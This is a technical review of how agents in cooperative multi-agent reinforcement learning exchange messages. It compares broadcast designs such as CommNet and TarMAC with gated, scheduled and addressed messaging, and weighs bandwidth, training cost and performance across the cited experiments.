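# Broadcast and Selective Messaging in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Bandwidth, Training Time and Performance

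## Why agents in a team need messages, and the two ways to send them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once by trial and error. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that turns what it has observed into an action. The environment returns rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the policies to increase those rewards. In cooperative tasks the agents work towards a common goal, and each usually observes only a small part of its surroundings. A teammate has often observed what an agent is missing, so researchers give agents a communication channel and let training determine what they send.

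Traffic Junction, a small simulated road crossing, shows why agents need messages. Cars enter a grid at random moments and follow assigned routes through an intersection. At every step, a car either moves forward one cell or brakes. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) removes the cars' vision, so each car observes only its own location. A car one cell short of the crossing then receives the same input whether the road is empty or another car is about to enter from the left. Without a message from the other car, it cannot learn to brake in one case and drive on in the other, however long it trains.

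They trained the cars with and without messages, using either one average reward for the whole team or a separate reward for each car. The figures are the percentage of successful episodes.

| Set-up | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages, team reward | 30.2 | 3.4 | 47.0 |
| No messages, individual rewards | 29.8 | 3.4 | 35.0 |
| Broadcast, team reward (CommNet) | 93.0 | 54.3 | 50.2 |
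| Broadcast, individual rewards (IC3Net) | 93.0 | 89.3 | 72.4 |

CommNet is an early design where every agent receives the average of its teammates' internal states. IC3Net adds individual rewards and a learned gate that controls whether an agent sends a message, but Singh and colleagues fixed the gate open for this task. So the cars in the last two rows all broadcast at every step, and the 35-point gap between them on the medium map comes from the reward scheme. The cars need messages on this task, but on the hard map, messages under a team reward barely helped (50.2 against 47.0, with a spread of about three points on each figure). The likely cause is credit assignment, the problem of working out which action or message caused a later reward.

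The original rules may explain why cars that don't communicate do better on the hard map than on the medium one. In *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016), cars enter the hard map at about half the total rate, and the grid is larger, with four junctions.

The value of a message depends on what its receiver cannot see. Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave each car a view of the 3×3 cells around it, and their best policy without communication failed in 9.4% of episodes, against 1.6% with CommNet. The advantage grew as they shrank the view. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) reports that one cell of vision gives cars enough time to react, so communication becomes trivial. The two results don't quite agree, but in both, vision determines how much communication helps.

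### The formal model

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple, which in slightly simplified letters reads

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle.$$

A team is a set $I$ of $N$ agents. The environment is in a state $s$ from the set $S$, and the agents do not observe this state directly. All agents act at the same time, each choosing an action $a_i$ from its own set $A_i$. The function $T(s, a, s')$ gives the probability that the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ changes state $s$ to $s'$, and $R(s, a)$ is the single reward the whole team receives. Each agent then gets an observation $o_i$ from its set $\Omega_i$, with probabilities given by $O$. The team aims to maximise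 the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$ over $H$ steps, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

A single observation rarely gives an agent enough information to act on, so its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ conditions on its history $h_i$, which is everything it has observed and done so far. The task's definition includes a single shared reward, but much of the literature doesn't follow this strictly. For example, IC3Net uses individual rewards, which strictly speaking make the task a more general kind of game.

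Amato also explains that if sending messages carries no penalty and they arrive instantly and without noise, no policy beats broadcast, where every agent shares its observation with all the others at every step, because the team then acts in effect as a single agent. Any advantage of selective messaging must therefore come from the limits of real channels and from training, which in practice does not find the optimal policy.

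Messages let agents act on each other's histories, which gives the training algorithm a much larger space of joint policies to search. For four agents with four actions, five possible observations and histories ten steps long, Amato counts about $10^{23{,}500{,}000}$ joint policies when each agent acts on its own history. When all of them act on everyone's history, the exponent has 29 digits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same point about their own system in *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, and add an auxiliary training objective because the task reward alone gives too little guidance for learning messages.

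Messages can even hurt performance. Singh and colleagues had ten StarCraft units search a map for one enemy unit. With a team reward, silent agents found it in 18.0% of episodes, while agents that broadcast through CommNet found it in 9.2%. The broadcasting units tended to gather at one point and explore together from there, which is a poor way to search a map.

### One step with messages

Adding communication splits each time step in two. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, write it as

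$$m_i = \mu_i(h_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i, \{m_j\}_{j \neq i}).$$

Agent $i$ forms a message $m_i$ from its own history, using a learned function $\mu_i$. It then chooses its action based on its history and the messages it has received. In most of these systems, a message is a short list of $d$ numbers whose meaning emerges in training. Agents can repeat the exchange for $r$ rounds before they act. Some designs instead deliver each message one step late, so in a task like Traffic Junction, an agent learns where another car was one step earlier.

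Sometimes agents only need to share what they currently see. In Traffic Junction, the positions of all the cars determine the state, so messages about current observations can in principle give each agent all the information it lacks. When a team searches for a hidden target that doesn't move, the cells that agents checked earlier also matter, so agents need memory as well as messages.

Nearly all the systems compared here learn by centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use information from every agent. For example, Canesse and colleagues train with a value function, an estimate of future reward, that takes in the observations of all agents at once. Once training ends, each agent runs on its own observations and the messages it receives. Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep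 Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* that the classical form of this scheme assumes no messages during execution, so a communicating team relaxes it. Some designs relax it much further by keeping a central unit running to collect and redistribute messages, which may be realistic in a warehouse but is a much stronger demand on a fleet of drones.

### Broadcast, selective messaging and four separate decisions

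In broadcast communication, every agent receives either all the agents' messages or one common signal made from them. In selective messaging, agents learn whether to send a message, whom to send it to, or whom to request one from. In a third arrangement, the relay network, the designer fixes a sparse pattern of links, and messages spread across the team in several hops.

The word "selective" blurs four decisions.

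An agent may use a gate to decide whether to send a message. When IC3Net's gate is open, the message goes to the whole team, so a system can be selective about when agents send and still broadcast.

Either the sender or the receiver can decide who receives a message. In *HiComm* (2026), the receiver decides by working out which group of objects it lacks information about, then which teammate is best placed to supply that information, and it sends that teammate a query. The teammate picks the relevant object from its own observation and returns a list of that object's features. A fair count of the communication includes both the query and the reply.

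When agents share a channel, they need a way to determine which of them can use it at each step. A scheduler is a learned or fixed rule for doing this. SchedNet, for example, uses a scheduler to select a limited number of agents, whose messages then go to all agents.

Finally, the receiver has to decide how much weight to give each message. With receiver attention, it does this with learned weights. In TarMAC (Targeted Multi-Agent Communication), for example, each message carries a signature, and the receiver compares the signatures with its own query to set the weights.

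Gates, addressing and schedulers can reduce what a team transmits. Receiver attention can't, because every message has already arrived by the time an agent computes its weights, and the signatures used to compute them add to the load. TarMAC uses receiver attention, but its name and much of the writing about it suggest that it reduces transmission. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, discusses it under selective communication, and Amato lists it among methods for learning whom to communicate with. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, separate the decision to communicate from the combining of received messages and classify TarMAC as full communication, which is the right classification for counting transmissions.

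Selective messaging saves bandwidth only under some conditions. A gate saves bandwidth only when it closes, and IC3Net's gate stayed effectively open in the fully cooperative tasks that Canesse and colleagues ran. Addressing messages to chosen recipients saves transmissions on point-to-point links, where each recipient needs a separate transmission. On a shared medium such as radio, one transmission can reach the whole team, so choosing one recipient saves little and the number of agents transmitting matters more.

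### The test environments

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of simulated tasks.

- **Predator-Prey.** Predators with limited vision search a square grid for a prey that doesn't move. The usual score is the number of steps until all have reached it, so lower is better. Singh and colleagues went from 3 predators on a 5×5 grid to 10 on a 20×20 grid.
- **Traffic Junction.** The car-crossing task described above, in easy, medium and hard versions. An episode succeeds if it ends without a collision.
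- **Navigation.** Agents in a bounded continuous space steer to individual goals without hitting one another. Each observes only its own position and velocity and the relative distance to its goal.
- **StarCraft micromanagement.** Each agent controls one unit in a small battle and sees only what is near it; the score is the win rate. SMAC is the standard set of such battles, built on StarCraft II, and SMACv2 randomises starting positions and unit types so that agents cannot rely on a memorised opening. Singh and colleagues used the older game, Brood War.
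- **MAgent Battle and Adversarial Pursuit.** Both are grid games for large teams. In Battle two teams try to eliminate each other. In Pursuit agents try to tag fleeing opponents and pay a penalty for a failed attempt. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *MAgent*, built the platform to host up to a million agents on one GPU server, but Li and colleagues trained teams of 20 to 64.
- **Infrastructure management planning (IMP).** Each agent looks after one component of an engineering system, such as an offshore wind farm, and chooses to inspect it, repair it or leave it alone. The team tries to keep both failure risk and cost low. Li and colleagues ran it with 50 and 100 agents and scored the results against expert-written rules, so a negative score means that the rules did better.

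Experimenters often adjust these tasks to make messages matter. For this reason, Singh and colleagues set the cars' vision to zero, and Li and colleagues chose small view ranges in MAgent. A large gain in such a setting is good evidence that a method can carry information the team needs, but a team with decent sensors may gain less.

### What to compare

Three quantities matter: bandwidth, training cost and performance.

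Bandwidth is the amount a trained team transmits per step. On point-to-point links, if each of $N$ agents sends $d$ numbers to $K$ recipients in each of $r$ rounds, the team sends $N \times K \times d \times r$ numbers. Under broadcast, $K$ is $N-1$, so the total grows roughly with the square of the team size. Training resources include the experience an algorithm needs, the computing time and the GPU memory. Performance is the task score, which is most informative when compared with a no-communication baseline, the same learning algorithm with the messages removed.

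Papers often report a gain in bandwidth, training time or performance while another of the three gets worse unnoticed. In many designs, for example, a single internal vector serves as both the message and the input from which the agent picks its action. Shrinking the message then shrinks the policy too, and the experiment can't show how much of the resulting drop in score comes from each. For this reason, Canesse and colleagues built their system, SLIM, around a separate message path. They also compare methods under a common per-agent budget, the normalised bandwidth $\beta$, though it leaves out packet headers, delay and contention for the channel.

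Extra communication rounds improve performance and can make up for messages that arrive a step late, but bandwidth rises in proportion to the number of rounds, $r$. Attention adds computation because each receiver must score every message it gets. Wittner reviewed 29 publications, found no method that was best for every problem, and called for standard benchmarks of system-level overhead.

Training memory is the easiest requirement to overlook, because it ends once the team is deployed. A method that learns which pairs of agents should be linked may send very little data at run time but need a lot of memory to train. When Li and colleagues compared methods on large teams, they left out every run that needed more than 40 GB of GPU memory. A method may be missing from their performance charts only because it exceeded this limit, so its absence doesn't show that it would have played badly.

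## How broadcast works

### What a free channel is worth

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, had already proved Amato's point that no policy beats broadcast on a free and perfect channel. Their proof is for agents that forget nothing, and it comes from planning theory, where the designer knows the rules of the task and computes the policies instead of training them.

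The proof shows that a team whose agents always send their complete observations can reproduce the actions of a team that communicates in any other way, including by staying silent or lying. Each agent in the sharing team has all the observations made so far, so it can work out which messages the other team would have sent and take the action that the other team would have taken. The best sharing policy therefore can't be worse than any other policy.

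Such a team amounts to a single agent whose observation is the list of all $N$ observations and whose action is the list of all $N$ actions. Each member can compute the same joint plan and carry out its own part.

This also makes planning easier. Without messages, or when sending them carries a penalty, finding the best policies is in general NEXP-complete, so the worst cases provably take more than polynomial time in the size of the problem. When messages carry no penalty, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like planning for one agent with partial observations. If the team's observations together determine the state, it can be solved in time polynomial in the number of world states, though Pynadath and Tambe point out that this number can be enormous.

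Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, asked what agents should send when each message carries a penalty, in teams whose pooled observations reveal the whole state. If the penalty is the same for every message, raw observations are as good as any other language, because no message can add information to them and a shorter one doesn't reduce the penalty. If the penalty depends on the content, two robots trying to meet on a grid might do better by sending one coordinate instead of two, or just the distance to a landmark they both know. Learned communication usually involves a similar choice, since a message has room for only $d$ numbers and training has to find which ones are worth sending.

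In practice, receiving every message can still leave a team worse off, because messages use bandwidth, many of them have to fit into a small input, and the agents have to learn how to use them. The difficulty of learning can be enough to hurt performance by itself. In *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained robots to put out fires on a 10×10 grid of buildings. Robots that observed the whole grid scored lower than robots trained by the same algorithm with a limited view, even though the extra information was complete and used no bandwidth. They suspect that the full view complicates learning. They scored the robots on games and team sizes outside the training set, so part of the gap may come from poor generalisation. In another of their tasks, where agents collect resources, a full view helped a great deal.

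### CommNet: every agent receives the average

CommNet and DIAL, both from 2016, are the starting points for most later designs. In CommNet, agent $i$ first turns its observation into a hidden state, a list of $d$ numbers $h_i^0$. The agents then exchange messages for $r$ rounds. In round $\ell$, each agent computes

$$h_i^{\ell+1} = f^{\ell}(h_i^{\ell}, c_i^{\ell}), \qquad c_i^{\ell+1} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} h_j^{\ell+1}.$$

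The function $f^{\ell}$ is a small neural network, identical for all agents. It combines the agent's own hidden state with $c_i^{\ell}$, the average of the other agents' hidden states. This average starts at zero. After the last round, a final layer turns the agent's hidden state into a probability for each action.

In CommNet, each agent sends its entire hidden state to every teammate. In the traffic experiments of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, the hidden state had size $d = 50$ and there were up to 10 cars, so a full grid would need $10 \times 9 \times 50 = 4{,}500$ numbers per round on point-to-point links. CommNet is therefore one of the designs in which a shorter message also means a smaller policy, unlike SLIM.

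Averaging gives the same result whatever order the messages arrive in, and it keeps the input to $f$ the same size however many agents there are. The same weights can therefore control a team as agents join or leave.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared CommNet with a more flexible design, a single large network that took in all the agents' states and chose all their actions. In principle, it could learn anything CommNet could. In a simulated battle between two teams of five, the large network won 17.7% of games, against 44.5% for CommNet and 34.2% for agents that didn't communicate. These figures are for the simplest of three network types, but with the other two the large network also did worse than no communication. Its unrestricted channel had many more connections to learn, and training didn't make good use of them.

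### DIAL: the receiver's error trains the sender

CommNet's agents can learn what to send because averaging is differentiable. If a receiver acts badly, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in each sender's message would have changed the outcome, and adjust the sender accordingly. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) measures the value of this feedback by comparing two systems, one with it and one without.

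In RIAL (Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning), sending a message is an action like any other, and the agent learns from the team's reward which messages help. A useful message doesn't increase that reward unless the receiver already knows how to interpret it, so sender and receiver each have to wait for the other to learn.

The system with feedback is DIAL (Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning). In training, the sender's output, a real number $m$, goes straight into the receiver's network, and the gradient of the receiver's error passes back through the same connection. The tasks allow only one-bit messages, so the channel works differently in training and in use:

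$$\hat m = \text{logistic}(m + \varepsilon) \ \text{ in training}, \qquad \hat m = \begin{cases}1 & m > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \ \text{ in use}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and the logistic function maps any number to between 0 and 1. The noise blurs values in the middle of that range, so the network learns to push $m$ far above or below zero. Rounding the result to a single bit then changes it little. Without the noise, the values bunched around the middle, where rounding loses the information they encode.

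A toy problem from the same paper shows why the gradient matters. Agent 1 observes a random bit and sends one bit to agent 2, which observes another random bit and picks one of two actions. The reward is +1 or −1, depending on both observed bits and the action. Until the agents share a code, agent 2 is right half the time whatever agent 1 sends, so every message has an average reward of zero and RIAL gives agent 1 no reason to prefer one over another. The gradient that DIAL passes back to agent 1 also depends on what agent 2 observed and did, and these gradients don't cancel out.

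The experiments support this. In one game, two agents each see a handwritten digit and must name the other's digit after five steps, sending one bit per step. The last bit arrives too late to use, leaving four, just enough to encode ten digits. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn. In a riddle where four prisoners can communicate only through a light switch, RIAL did no better than agents without messages unless all the agents shared one network.

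DIAL introduced a training method more than it demonstrated broadcast at scale. Foerster and colleagues tested it on two to four agents. With two agents, broadcasting a message is the same as addressing it, and in the prisoner riddle only the prisoner in the room receives the bit. Zhu and colleagues list DIAL among the systems that concatenate received messages instead of averaging them. This preserves every message, but the receiver's input grows with the number of agents.

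### How averaging dilutes a message

Suppose only one teammate has observed anything useful to an agent. In a team of $N$, CommNet's average gives that teammate's message a weight of $1/(N-1)$, which is 0.25 in a team of 5 and about 0.01 in a team of 100.

With 100 agents, the receiver's network can undo the small weight on a useful message by multiplying its input by 99, but this also multiplies the other messages. If those $N-2$ messages vary independently, each by as much as the useful one, their sum varies $\sqrt{N-2}$ times as much. This is about 1.7 times for 5 agents and 9.9 times for 100.

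Senders can prevent this by sending something close to zero when they have nothing to report. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that cars in Traffic Junction had learned to do this. Many of their messages contributed almost nothing to the receivers' states, even when the senders' own hidden states were far from zero. They attribute this to the broadcast channel, where "if everyone talks at the same time, no-one can understand". Sending near-zero messages saves no bandwidth, because a list of 50 near-zero numbers takes as much bandwidth as any other list of 50 numbers.

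Another remedy is to average over fewer agents. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues averaged only over nearby cars on the hard map, 21.1% of episodes failed, compared with 22.5% under full broadcast. Failure rates varied by several percentage points between runs, so leaving out the distant cars made no measurable difference.

### TarMAC: the receiver weighs the messages

Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, left the broadcast in place and replaced the average. Each agent sends a message in two parts, a signature $k_j$ of 16 numbers and a value $v_j$ of 32. The signature indicates what sort of agent the message would be useful to, and the value is the content. Each receiver computes a query $q_i$ from its own hidden state, which it doesn't send, and compares it with every signature:

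$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{16})}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{16})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

The score $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{16}$ is high when the query and signature match. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the agent uses the weighted sum $c_i$ at the next time step.

In one test by Das and colleagues, four agents search a picture for different colours. When agent 2 crosses a blue patch, agent 4, which is looking for blue, starts giving agent 2's messages a high weight and later arrives at the patch. The researchers think the signature encodes the colour agent 2 is on and the value encodes its position.

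Attention can undo the dilution. If all the scores are equal, a softmax over the $N-1$ teammates gives each one a weight of $1/(N-1)$, exactly as in CommNet. Now let the useful message score $s$ points more than the other $N-2$, which tie. Its weight is

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + (N-2)},$$

and this reaches one half when $s = \ln(N-2)$. The lead it needs is about 1.1 for 5 agents and 4.6 for 100. TarMAC's softmax also includes the receiver's own message, so the exact figure is $\ln(N-1)$, which is 1.4 for 5 agents and still 4.6 for 100. Because the scores are divided by $\sqrt{16} = 4$, the raw match between query and signature has to be about 18 points better in the larger team.

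A network can produce a score lead that grows with the logarithm of the team size. But the receiver has to learn which message should get that lead, and if two messages are equally useful, neither can get more than half the weight.

Like all receiver attention, this saves no transmission. Das and colleagues write that each agent broadcasts its message, signature and value together. They also warn that a softmax weight never reaches zero, so some of every sender's state leaks to every receiver, including opponents in a competitive game. For such games, they added IC3Net's gate.

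They compared TarMAC with averaged messages on several tasks. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Task | No messages | Averaged messages | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents, all seeking red, 30×30 picture | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| 4 agents, all seeking red, 50×50 picture | 83.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| 4 agents, seeking different colours, 50×50 picture | 69.1 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| 4 agents, finding a fireplace in a 3D house | 62.1 | 64.3 | 68.9 |
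| Traffic Junction, hard, one round | 74.1 | 78.9 | 84.6 |

When all four agents were looking for the same colour, attention did no better than averaging. When their goals differed, it did 3.4 points better, with a standard error of more than 2 points on each figure. This fits the idea that attention helps when receivers need different messages, but the evidence is weak. A second round of messages helped much more, raising TarMAC's score on the hard junction from 84.6% to 97.1%. Cutting the message value to a single number made little difference.

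### When the plain average wins

Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023) compared averaging directly with attention in *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* and found that averaging did as well or better in every setting. In their task, each agent receives one of two labels and has to say how many of the others have the same label. The agents exchange messages of 16 numbers once before answering. The scores below are the fraction of agents that answered correctly, with three possible labels.

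| Agents | No messages | Average | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.379 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.149 | 0.930 | 0.858 |
| 16 | 0.073 | 0.564 | 0.492 |
| 24 | 0.065 | 0.381 | 0.363 |

The gap between averaging and attention doesn't keep widening as the team grows, and for 8 agents or more it is smaller than the spread between runs in at least one of the two columns. The gap is clearer when the agents have to tell more labels apart. With 3 agents and 24 labels, averaging scored 0.993 and attention 0.847. Attention also trained more slowly, since it has three extra layers to learn.

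Averaging worked because the senders learned to write messages that kept their information when averaged. Vanneste and colleagues examined a small case with 3 agents, 8 labels and messages of four numbers. The agents used only two of the four. From one label to the next, one number rose roughly exponentially and the other logarithmically, so the messages lay along a curve. A receiver gets the midpoint between two points on this curve. Because the curve bends, nearly every pair of labels has a distinct midpoint, and only two pairs had almost the same one. The receiver could therefore recover both labels from a single average.

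The task also favours averaging, because an agent counting matching labels needs every message equally and gains nothing from being able to ignore some. Every method got worse as the team grew, partly because there were more possible answers. Each episode lasted just one step. The experiment is good evidence that an average can carry more information than its dilution suggests, but it doesn't test the case where one message in a hundred matters.

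The softmax may be part of attention's difficulty. In *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), TarMAC performed poorly or failed to train in some experiments. A modified version did better. It gives each message its own weight between 0 and 1 regardless of the others, so two useful messages can both count fully. Irrelevant messages can still dilute useful ones, though, because 98 of them with a weight of 0.01 each can add up to nearly as much as one message at full weight.

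### One signal from a hub or a coach

Broadcast can also mean that one unit sends and all the others receive. In *Revisiting the Master-Slave Architecture in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a central agent receives information from each of the others and broadcasts its output back to all of them. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a common message. The agents can still act differently, because a further module combines the central agent's state with each agent's own state to produce a different action proposal for each.

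CommNet could use a hub without changing its results. The hub would add up all the hidden states and broadcast the total, and each agent would subtract its own state and divide by $N-1$. For 100 agents on point-to-point links, that takes 100 messages to the hub and 100 back, where all-to-all broadcast takes 9,900. On a shared radio channel, a hub wouldn't reduce the number of transmissions, since 100 agents transmitting once each already reach everybody. TarMAC can't use a common total because every receiver weights the messages differently, so a hub would have to compute a separate result for each agent.

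In COPA, a coach-player system by Liu and colleagues, the coach observes the entire environment, while the players observe only what is near them. Every $T$ steps, the coach computes a separate strategy for each player and sends it as a short vector of numbers. The player bases its actions on this strategy and its own observations until the next strategy arrives. Liu and colleagues call this broadcasting, although each player receives its own vector rather than a common signal.

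Liu and colleagues tried intervals from 2 to 24 steps between instructions in the resource task, and performance was best at 4. More frequent instructions may have done worse because players behave more consistently when their strategy stays the same for a while. Giving all the players the full view every 4 steps, with no coach, barely improved on giving them only local views, while the coach did far better at the same interval. The players could use a short instruction much more easily than a full view that they had to interpret themselves.

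Part of the coach's advantage came from an extra training objective, which rewards strategies that an observer could identify from the player's later behaviour. Coached players did better than players with a permanent full view only when trained with this objective; otherwise the two did about equally well.

The coach can also skip a message when the new strategy is within a distance $\delta$ of the old one. Liu and colleagues proved a limit on how far this can put the team below the best possible value:

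$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2(N\eta\delta + \kappa)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\eta$ measures how strongly the team's value reacts to a change in one strategy, and $\kappa$ is the error in the learned value estimates. For a fixed $\delta$, the limit loosens as the team grows. It is also very loose to begin with, since a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 multiplies the errors by 200. In the experiments, the coach could cut its messages to about 13% of steps before performance dropped much, even with team sizes it hadn't trained on.

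That 13% includes only what the coach sends. Liu and colleagues give the coach its view of the whole environment directly. If the coach had to assemble that view from the players' sensors, every player would have to report to it, and those reports would also count toward the bandwidth.

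## How agents choose when to speak and whom to address

### When to speak

The simplest way to reduce a broadcasting team's traffic is to let its agents stay silent. IC3Net's gate is a small network that takes the agent's hidden state $h_i$ and outputs $g_i$, which is 1 for sending and 0 for silence. With gates, CommNet's average becomes

$$c_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j h_j.$$

The gate either sends a message or blocks it, so the gradient that trains CommNet's messages can't pass through the gate. The agent learns to control the gate as it learns any other action, by trying both options and finding which brings more reward.

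The reward explains why this gate stayed effectively open in the fully cooperative tasks that Canesse and colleagues ran. Let $V_1$ be the team's expected return if an agent sends its message and $V_0$ the expected return if it doesn't. Training pushes the gate open or shut according to $V_1 - V_0$. This difference is positive for a useful message. For a useless one it is near zero, because the receivers can learn to ignore the message, so nothing pushes the gate shut. Training favors silence only when a message does harm, for example by diluting the average, and that small effect is easily lost in the noise of the team's reward. Competing agents have a stronger incentive to stay silent, since a message may help a rival.

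A price on sending changes this. If each message costs $\lambda$, an agent should send only when

$$V_1 - V_0 > \lambda.$$

ATOC (2018) and Gated-ACML (2019) train agents to send a message only when it is predicted to raise the reward by more than a threshold. During training, a critic, the network that estimates future reward, compares the expected reward with and without the message. The critic uses information that a deployed agent doesn't have, so a separate gate network learns to predict from the agent's own observation whether the gain exceeds the threshold. In ATOC, an agent that decides to communicate also forms a temporary group with nearby agents. In Gated-ACML, agents send their messages to a central node, which processes them and sends the results to the agents.

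The threshold is in units of reward, so it is hard to relate to a channel's capacity. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Event-Triggered Communication Network with Limited-Bandwidth Constraint for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that these gates use only the current observation. An agent can therefore keep sending a message that its teammates already have.

ETCNet gives the gate two inputs, the current message and the last message the agent sent. When an agent stays silent, its teammates keep using its last message, whereas the earlier systems use zeros instead. The agent can therefore base its decision on whether the old message is still good enough. In one episode with two agents heading for moving destinations, the blue agent stayed silent when the red agent's destination moved, because the old message still pointed the red agent the right way. It sent a new message once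 the old one would have misled the red agent.

ETCNet trains in two stages. The agents first learn their messages and actions with every gate open. The researchers then freeze those networks and train only the gates, subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward each time an agent sends. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while agents send more often than the channel allows and lowers it when they send less. For a two-level signal, the allowed sending probability is

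$$p \le \frac{4B}{\ln(2\pi e v)\,N(N-1)\,d\,F},$$

where $B$ is the bandwidth, $v$ the variance of the message values and $F$ the number of steps per second. The factor $N(N-1)$ charges for every recipient separately, which suits point-to-point links better than radio.

With two agents, six numbers per message, 45 steps per second and a bandwidth of 170, Hu and colleagues get a limit of about 50%. Getting that figure requires the natural logarithm, which measures information in nats, but the channel's capacity is in bits. With base-2 logarithms throughout, the limit would be about 35%, so the 50% limit allows more traffic than the channel could carry. The comparison between methods still holds because Hu and colleagues used the same sending rate for all of them. The figures below count the steps taken to finish the task, so lower is better.

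| Method | Navigation, 2 agents, 50% | Predator-Prey, 3 agents, 33% | Predator-Prey, 4 agents, 25% | Predator-Prey, 4 agents, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent sends | 16.2 | 50.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| ETCNet | 16.5 | 54.6 | 47.8 | 46.0 |
| Gated-ACML | 33.8 | 65.9 | 70.7 | 46.3 |
| SchedNet | 39.5 | 55.0 | 45.5 | 46.7 |
| Random silence | 35.1 | 85.3 | 73.9 | 59.6 |

ETCNet performs far better than the other methods in navigation, where each agent can see its partner's destination but not its own and so depends on its partner's messages. In Predator-Prey, ETCNet and SchedNet perform about the same, and the difference between them is much smaller than the variation between episodes (about 17 steps). Part of ETCNet's lead may come from holding old messages rather than from its gate. When the researchers replaced the held messages with zeros, the agents went back towards sending all the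 time. When they removed the last sent message from the gate's input, the agents sent more often and performed worse.

Holding messages has a weakness that these tests don't cover. If a message gets lost, the sender's gate compares new messages with one the receiver never got.

### Who gets the channel

When agents on a shared radio channel all transmit at once, their messages collide. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2019) built SchedNet for this case in *Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, every agent computes a priority from its own observation, and the $k$ agents with the highest priorities broadcast to all agents in range. Kim and colleagues argue that this ranking can be produced without a central unit by using Wi-Fi's method of sharing a channel, where devices listen before they transmit. Later critics still counted the apparent need for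 a central unit against SchedNet.

Picking the top $k$ has no useful gradient, so SchedNet trains the priorities through the critic. The critic takes the priorities as an input and learns how the team's expected reward depends on them. Each agent then shifts its priority in the direction that the critic predicts will raise that reward. The message encoder and the action network learn at the same time from the same critic, so the priority, encoder and action networks must each adapt to changes in the other two.

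In one test, four predators chased a prey, and only one predator could send a message at each step. One predator saw a 5×5 area and the others 3×3. SchedNet performed 43% better than round robin, in which agents take turns. In a sample of 25 steps, the agent with the wider view spoke 14 times and the others 3, 4 and 4 times. A fixed rule that favoured this agent might have captured part of the gain. The scheduling rule also made a large difference. When SchedNet drew the speaker at random, with higher-priority agents more likely to be chosen, it did about as well as round robin or agents with no messages.

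Kim and colleagues also tested a round-robin version of DIAL, in which agents took turns sending and reused old messages from the others, and they blamed the outdated messages for its poor result. Hu and colleagues found that old messages help. The results probably differ because of when agents refresh their messages. ETCNet's agents send again when an old message becomes misleading, while round-robin agents send on a fixed schedule, which DIAL's agents had not trained under.

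A scheduler caps traffic, but SchedNet fills all $k$ slots even when no agent has anything useful to send. Its agents also set their priorities without knowing what the others see, so two agents looking at the same prey may both claim a slot to report it.

### Whom to address

If a gate decides only whether each agent speaks, a team of ten has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible communication patterns at each step. If each agent can choose any subset of the others as recipients, there are $2^{90}$ patterns, or about $10^{27}$, so agents need some way to narrow the choice.

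I2C (Individually Inferred Communication, 2020) does so by asking how much a teammate influences the agent's own choice. In training, it compares two probability distributions over agent $i$'s actions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(a_i \mid a_{-i}, o)\ \|\ P(a_i \mid a_{-ij}, o)\big).$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ compares two distributions over agent $i$'s actions, both given everyone's observations $o$. One takes into account the actions $a_{-i}$ of all the other agents, and the other leaves out agent $j$'s action. The divergence is zero when the distributions match. Suppose a car would brake with probability 0.9 if it knew what another car was about to do, and 0.5 if it didn't. The divergence is 0.37. For a distant car whose action changes the probability only from 0.50 to 0.52, it is below 0.001. A teammate is worth contacting if the divergence is above a threshold, and a small network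 learns to predict whether it is from the agent's own observation and the teammate's identity.

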